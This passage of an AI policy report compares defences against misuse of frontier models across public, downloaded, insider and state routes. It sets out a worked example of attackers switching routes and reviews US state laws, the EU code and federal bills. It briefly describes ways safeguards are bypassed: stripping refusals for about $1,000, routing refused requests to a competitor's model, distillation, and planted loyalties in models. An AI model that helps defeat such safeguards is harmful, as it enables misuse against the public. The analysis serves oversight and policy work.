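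Legislators can oversee both companies and presidents if they know what is happening. Davidson and colleagues want legislators from all major parties to learn what the strongest internal models can do, who uses them and how much computing power they use. A legislature would also need its own technical staff, or it would have to rely on explanations from the people it was supposed to check.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment on internal controls. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) says the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. These boards have no authority over a president, though they might restrain their own chief executives.

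A leader with enough support could remove many of these safeguards before seizing power. Davidson and colleagues reply that many potential plotters would act only if they had an easy chance. Shared access and divided command would make such chances rarer, but would be much less effective against a president who had planned a coup for years and whose party controlled the legislature.

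## How the defences interact and what the law covers

Most defences protect only some routes to a model. In the table, "partly" means a defence stops some people or some kinds of harm, but not a determined or well-placed attacker.

| Defence | Public product | Downloaded model | Stolen or distilled copy | Insider | State programme | Who operates it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Partly | No | No | Partly, unless staff have a helpful-only model | Partly, until the state holds the weights | Developer | Refuses some honest requests |
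| Classifiers, logs and bans | Partly | No | No | Only if the company applies them to staff | Only when state hackers use a commercial service | Developer | Blocked work, less privacy |
| Filtering training data | Partly | Partly, for biology more than hacking | Partly | Partly | Little | Developer, before training | Loses some useful knowledge |
| Securing the weights | No | No | Partly against theft, not against distillation | Partly | Not yet against the strongest states | Developer, with government help at the highest level | Slower research |
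| Least access, internal logs, joint approval | No | No | Partly against theft | Partly, but weak against executives | No | Company, with outside assessors | Delays, less privacy for staff |
| Training records and model audits | No | No | No | Partly, against planted loyalties | Partly, if a state tampers with a supplier's model | Company and outside auditors | Storage, deep access for outsiders |
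| Courts and legislatures | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly, where they are independent | Governments | Slow, and a burden on honest developers |
| DNA screening, faster software repairs | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Little for biology, partly for hacking | DNA suppliers, software makers and users | Every supplier has to take part |

A defence often burdens people other than those it protects. Joint approval slows down a company's researchers, while most of the benefit goes to outsiders who might otherwise be attacked. Anthropic describes a similar problem between companies in its scaling policy. If one developer paused to add safeguards and the rest carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic would therefore like outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough.

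### When attackers change route

People who fail by one route may try another, as happened in two cases from Anthropic's service. The platform that gave life scientists covert access to Claude sent requests that Claude refused to a competitor's model. Z.ai turned to less protected models when Fable 5's safeguards spoiled its results.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how such switching can cancel out the benefit of a defence. For each route, the expected number of successful serious attacks in a year is the number of attempts, times the chance of getting usable access to a model, times the chance that someone with access succeeds.

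| Route | Attempts a year | Chance of usable access | Chance of success with access | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public product | 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Downloaded model | 200 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.1 |
| Insider | 2 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| State | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | | 0.23 |

A total of 0.23 means roughly one successful attack every four years. Suppose better filters halve the chance of usable access to the public product. Expected successes by that route fall to 0.01, and the total falls to 0.22. But if 100 of the thousand people then download a model instead, attempts by that route rise to 300 and its expected successes to 0.15. The total rises to 0.27, higher than before the filters improved. About 20 people switching would be enough to cancel the benefit.

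This assumes that people who switch are as capable as those who already use downloaded models. Someone who gives up on a chatbot may struggle to run a large model. If each person who switched had a 0.0001 chance of success instead of 0.0005, 100 of them would add only 0.01, and the total would return to about 0.23.

Defences outside the model are harder to escape by switching routes. If DNA screening and faster repairs halved the chance of success on every route except the state's, the total would fall to 0.165. Closing the public product completely would reduce it only to 0.21, even if nobody switched to another route.

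The calculation's biggest omission is severity, since it treats every success as equally bad. The state route accounts for 43% of the expected successes. If a state's attack did 100 times as much damage as any other, that route would account for about 99% of the expected damage, and filters on a public product would hardly reduce the total.

The calculation also leaves out deterrence. Some people who run into a filter, or who know that a company keeps logs, will give up instead of switching. Their failed attempts can also lead investigators to them. Fear of retaliation may stop a state, whatever its chance of success.

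The routes also affect one another, which a simple sum leaves out. If a thief publishes stolen weights, anyone can download the model, so one security failure can raise the number of attempts on another route for years. And the calculation gives no value to legitimate work, which a developer could end by closing its product.

Nobody has reliable figures for most of these quantities, so the example can't show whether better filters raise or lower the real total. To find out, a developer would need to know how many of the people it blocks go elsewhere and how well they do there.

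### When one defence weakens another

Secrecy about security hinders both thieves and outside reviewers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, is meant to allow outside review while keeping security details from thieves. From 2028, an independent auditor must check each large developer every year, with access to unredacted documents. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises, and may forbid taking notes or removing copies. State officials can ask to see the auditor's report, but the developer may redact it.

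Anthropic's voluntary rules handle redactions better in one respect. An outside reviewer of its risk reports would see everything except what the company has to withhold for legal reasons, and would publish an opinion on whether the public redactions were reasonable. The company picks the reviewer, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the choice.

The conflict is less severe for the weights. An inspector can watch staff run a test without taking a copy of the model, so oversight need not create another target for thieves. Sharing a list of security gaps is riskier because the list is a small file that a thief could use immediately.

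Wide access limits how much power a strong model gives to a few people, but it also lets more people misuse the model. The calculation above can't help with this choice because it leaves out the risk of a coup. Minimising its total would mean restricting the strongest models to as few people as possible, which is the situation Davidson and colleagues fear. Their compromise is to share each dangerous ability among several independent bodies.

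Closing legitimate routes can make illegitimate ones more attractive, as Anthropic expects to happen with distillation and weight theft. A developer should therefore strengthen its security before tightening checks on its service, or at least at the same time.

Honest users also switch to other sources of AI, as Hugging Face did when it used a Z.ai model during its breach. If Anthropic gave vetted access to some civilian scientists at adversarial state institutions, it would get names and logs that a reseller hides, but it may have good reason to refuse such access in the most dangerous fields.

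### What the state laws and the EU code require

Three American states have passed laws on the most capable models. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* originally differed, but the state replaced its text with one close to California's. The governor signed the new version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois used much of the same wording and added audits.

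The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging that developers should publish a safety framework and put it into practice.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025 |
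| Models covered by the strictest rules | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Same | Same | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Internal use | Confidential risk summaries, normally every three months | Same | Same | Exempts some purely internal uses |
| Security of weights | Developer describes its practices | Same | Same, with an audit | Protection against insiders and outsiders who don't work for states |
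| Stolen weights | Report within 15 days, but only after death or injury | Within 72 hours, with the same limit | Within 72 hours, with the same limit | Report a serious breach within five days |
| Government | Excludes risks from lawful federal activity | Same, and covers only nongovernmental developers | Same as New York | Excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |
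| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws mainly require companies to describe what they do. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks and protects against them. The state can fine the developer for breaking its own framework or making misleading statements about the framework. None of the three laws sets a minimum level of security or forbids releasing a model above a certain level of danger. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so damage to its reputation may matter more.

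### Coverage by route

**Public products.** Most of the misuse Anthropic has reported is outside the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. To qualify, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. In the spying operation of September 2025, people reviewed Claude's findings and approved the attacks, so on a plain reading it would not qualify even if it had done billions of dollars of damage. Ordinary criminal law still applies to the attackers, but the developer's duties under these state laws may not apply.

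The laws also set a baseline for marginal risk by excluding risk from information that is publicly available in a similar form from a source other than another general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore can't use this exclusion by pointing out that a downloadable model gives the same answer. This is a sensible way to stop small increases in risk from adding up.

Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment under all three state laws, because they define deployment to include letting others modify or copy a model. The developer must publish a report when it releases the model. A large developer has to summarise its risk assessments, but the laws do not explicitly require it to test a maliciously fine-tuned version. A smaller developer only has to state basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. This spares small companies a heavy burden, but it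 also lets them publish the weights of a dangerous model without telling the public how they assessed the risks.

Someone who removes a model's refusals for about $1,000 doesn't become a frontier developer, because they have used far too little computing power to meet the threshold. The threshold can also miss the original model if its developer finds a more efficient way to train it. California's lawmakers noted that smaller companies or less advanced models might later pose catastrophic risks, and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

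The EU code goes further by calling for safeguards that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how the developer releases the model. Nobody has found a reliable way to do this for a downloadable model, so a strict reading of the code would make it hard to publish one that relies on refusals to keep users from its dangerous abilities.

All three state laws require large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased" weights from unauthorised copying or changes by insiders and outsiders, but none defines "unreleased". The term presumably covers the weights of a closed model that customers use through a service, since the developer has not released the weights themselves, but a regulator should confirm this. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects the way California implements its law to affect AI policy well beyond the state.

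Reporting is the weakest part, because the unauthorised copying of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could steal a company's strongest model and use it quietly for years without the company having to report the theft. If the theft eventually led to a death, the report would come too late to warn the people who could have prepared. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious breaches is much more useful.

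The code also has a gap, because its security commitment doesn't apply to a model less capable than one people can already download. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months on average, so a closed model could lose this protection within a year of its release. The exemption makes sense if a thief wants general ability, but a stolen model might still be better at one dangerous task than any model available to download.

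None of the state laws mentions distillation, in which a rival can collect millions of a model's answers to train its own model without copying any weights. A developer may choose to cover distillation in its framework.

**Misuse by insiders.** The California and New York laws apply to a model before its release. A large developer's framework must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and the company must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York added these summaries to match California's law. The summaries are usually due every three months. A developer can choose another reasonable schedule in California, but needs the regulator's agreement to change it in New York.

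Neither of Anthropic's contractor incidents would have been a critical safety incident under the laws' definitions. The eleven months without biological filters led to no known harm, and the contractors who accessed Mythos Preview used the model without taking its weights. Letting contractors test a model also doesn't count as deployment, so it doesn't trigger a public report. Anthropic could face a fine if it had promised working filters in the framework it publishes under California's law. But the company covers these legal duties in documents separate from its scaling policy, so breaking the policy does not automatically break the law. Anthropic also recommends that controls bind even the chief executive, but this is not a legal duty.

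The new whistleblower rules in California and Illinois protect only employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, although other employees may have rights under older laws. California dropped contractors from its bill before passing it, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Large developers in both states must offer an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with directors and senior officers every quarter. The laws allow developers to withhold a report from an officer it accuses, but don't require them to. New York's act adds no whistleblower protection.

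A framework has to cover unauthorised changes to weights by insiders, which should include an engineer secretly planting a loyalty in a model, but a change ordered by the chief executive might count as authorised. The definition of catastrophic risk also omits helping someone seize power. A coup might qualify if a model killed dozens of people without human supervision, but a leader who gave the model its orders would be supervising it.

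**State programmes.** New York and Illinois cover only developers outside government, so a government laboratory that trained its own model would have no duties under their laws. Both states and California exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Such conflicts may be rare, because a company can usually publish a safety framework and still supply the Pentagon. Even so, the three laws offer almost no protection against misuse by the US government, the government best able to obtain the models.

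Part of this gap is unavoidable, because an American state has little power over federal agencies and none over a foreign intelligence service. The EU's exclusion is more of a choice, because its member states wanted to keep control of national security. Limits on their military and intelligence use of AI therefore depend mainly on national law and treaties.

### What Congress may add

By early December 2026, no federal bill on frontier models had become law. The most advanced proposals would give the government powers that the state laws lack.

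On 23 July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four cosponsors from both parties (LessWrong, *Congress moves at tech pace*). The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). A separate Senate draft in September would also have overridden state AI laws, in exchange for imposing a duty of care on developers and letting the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

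Later versions leave more to the states. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the revised FRONTIER Act with two other proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 19 November. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists required safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The Act would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Its proposed liability for a model's unintended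 actions targets malfunctions, so it might not help victims of deliberate misuse.

An emergency power to stop a model works only while the developer controls that model, so for open-weight models the important decision comes before release. The MONITOR Act would require government approval at that stage, though similar models from abroad might still be available. The approval process would also give officials early knowledge of the strongest models and a say in who gets them, so Congress would need to oversee how officials used this knowledge and influence.

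Developers are trying to influence the result. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now. Such a bill is hard to reconcile with the company's stated wish for outside bodies to judge developers' safety arguments.

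*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, another federal proposal, addresses military use more directly. It would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI, as they do for nuclear facilities, and station federal examiners at companies to test protections against theft and misuse. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would need a documented risk assessment and independent testing before use. Contractors would have to disclose known risks and could face penalties for hiding them. These rules would reduce the risk that a military model fails in a way its operators don't expect, but they would not limit what a government could do with a model that works as it intends.
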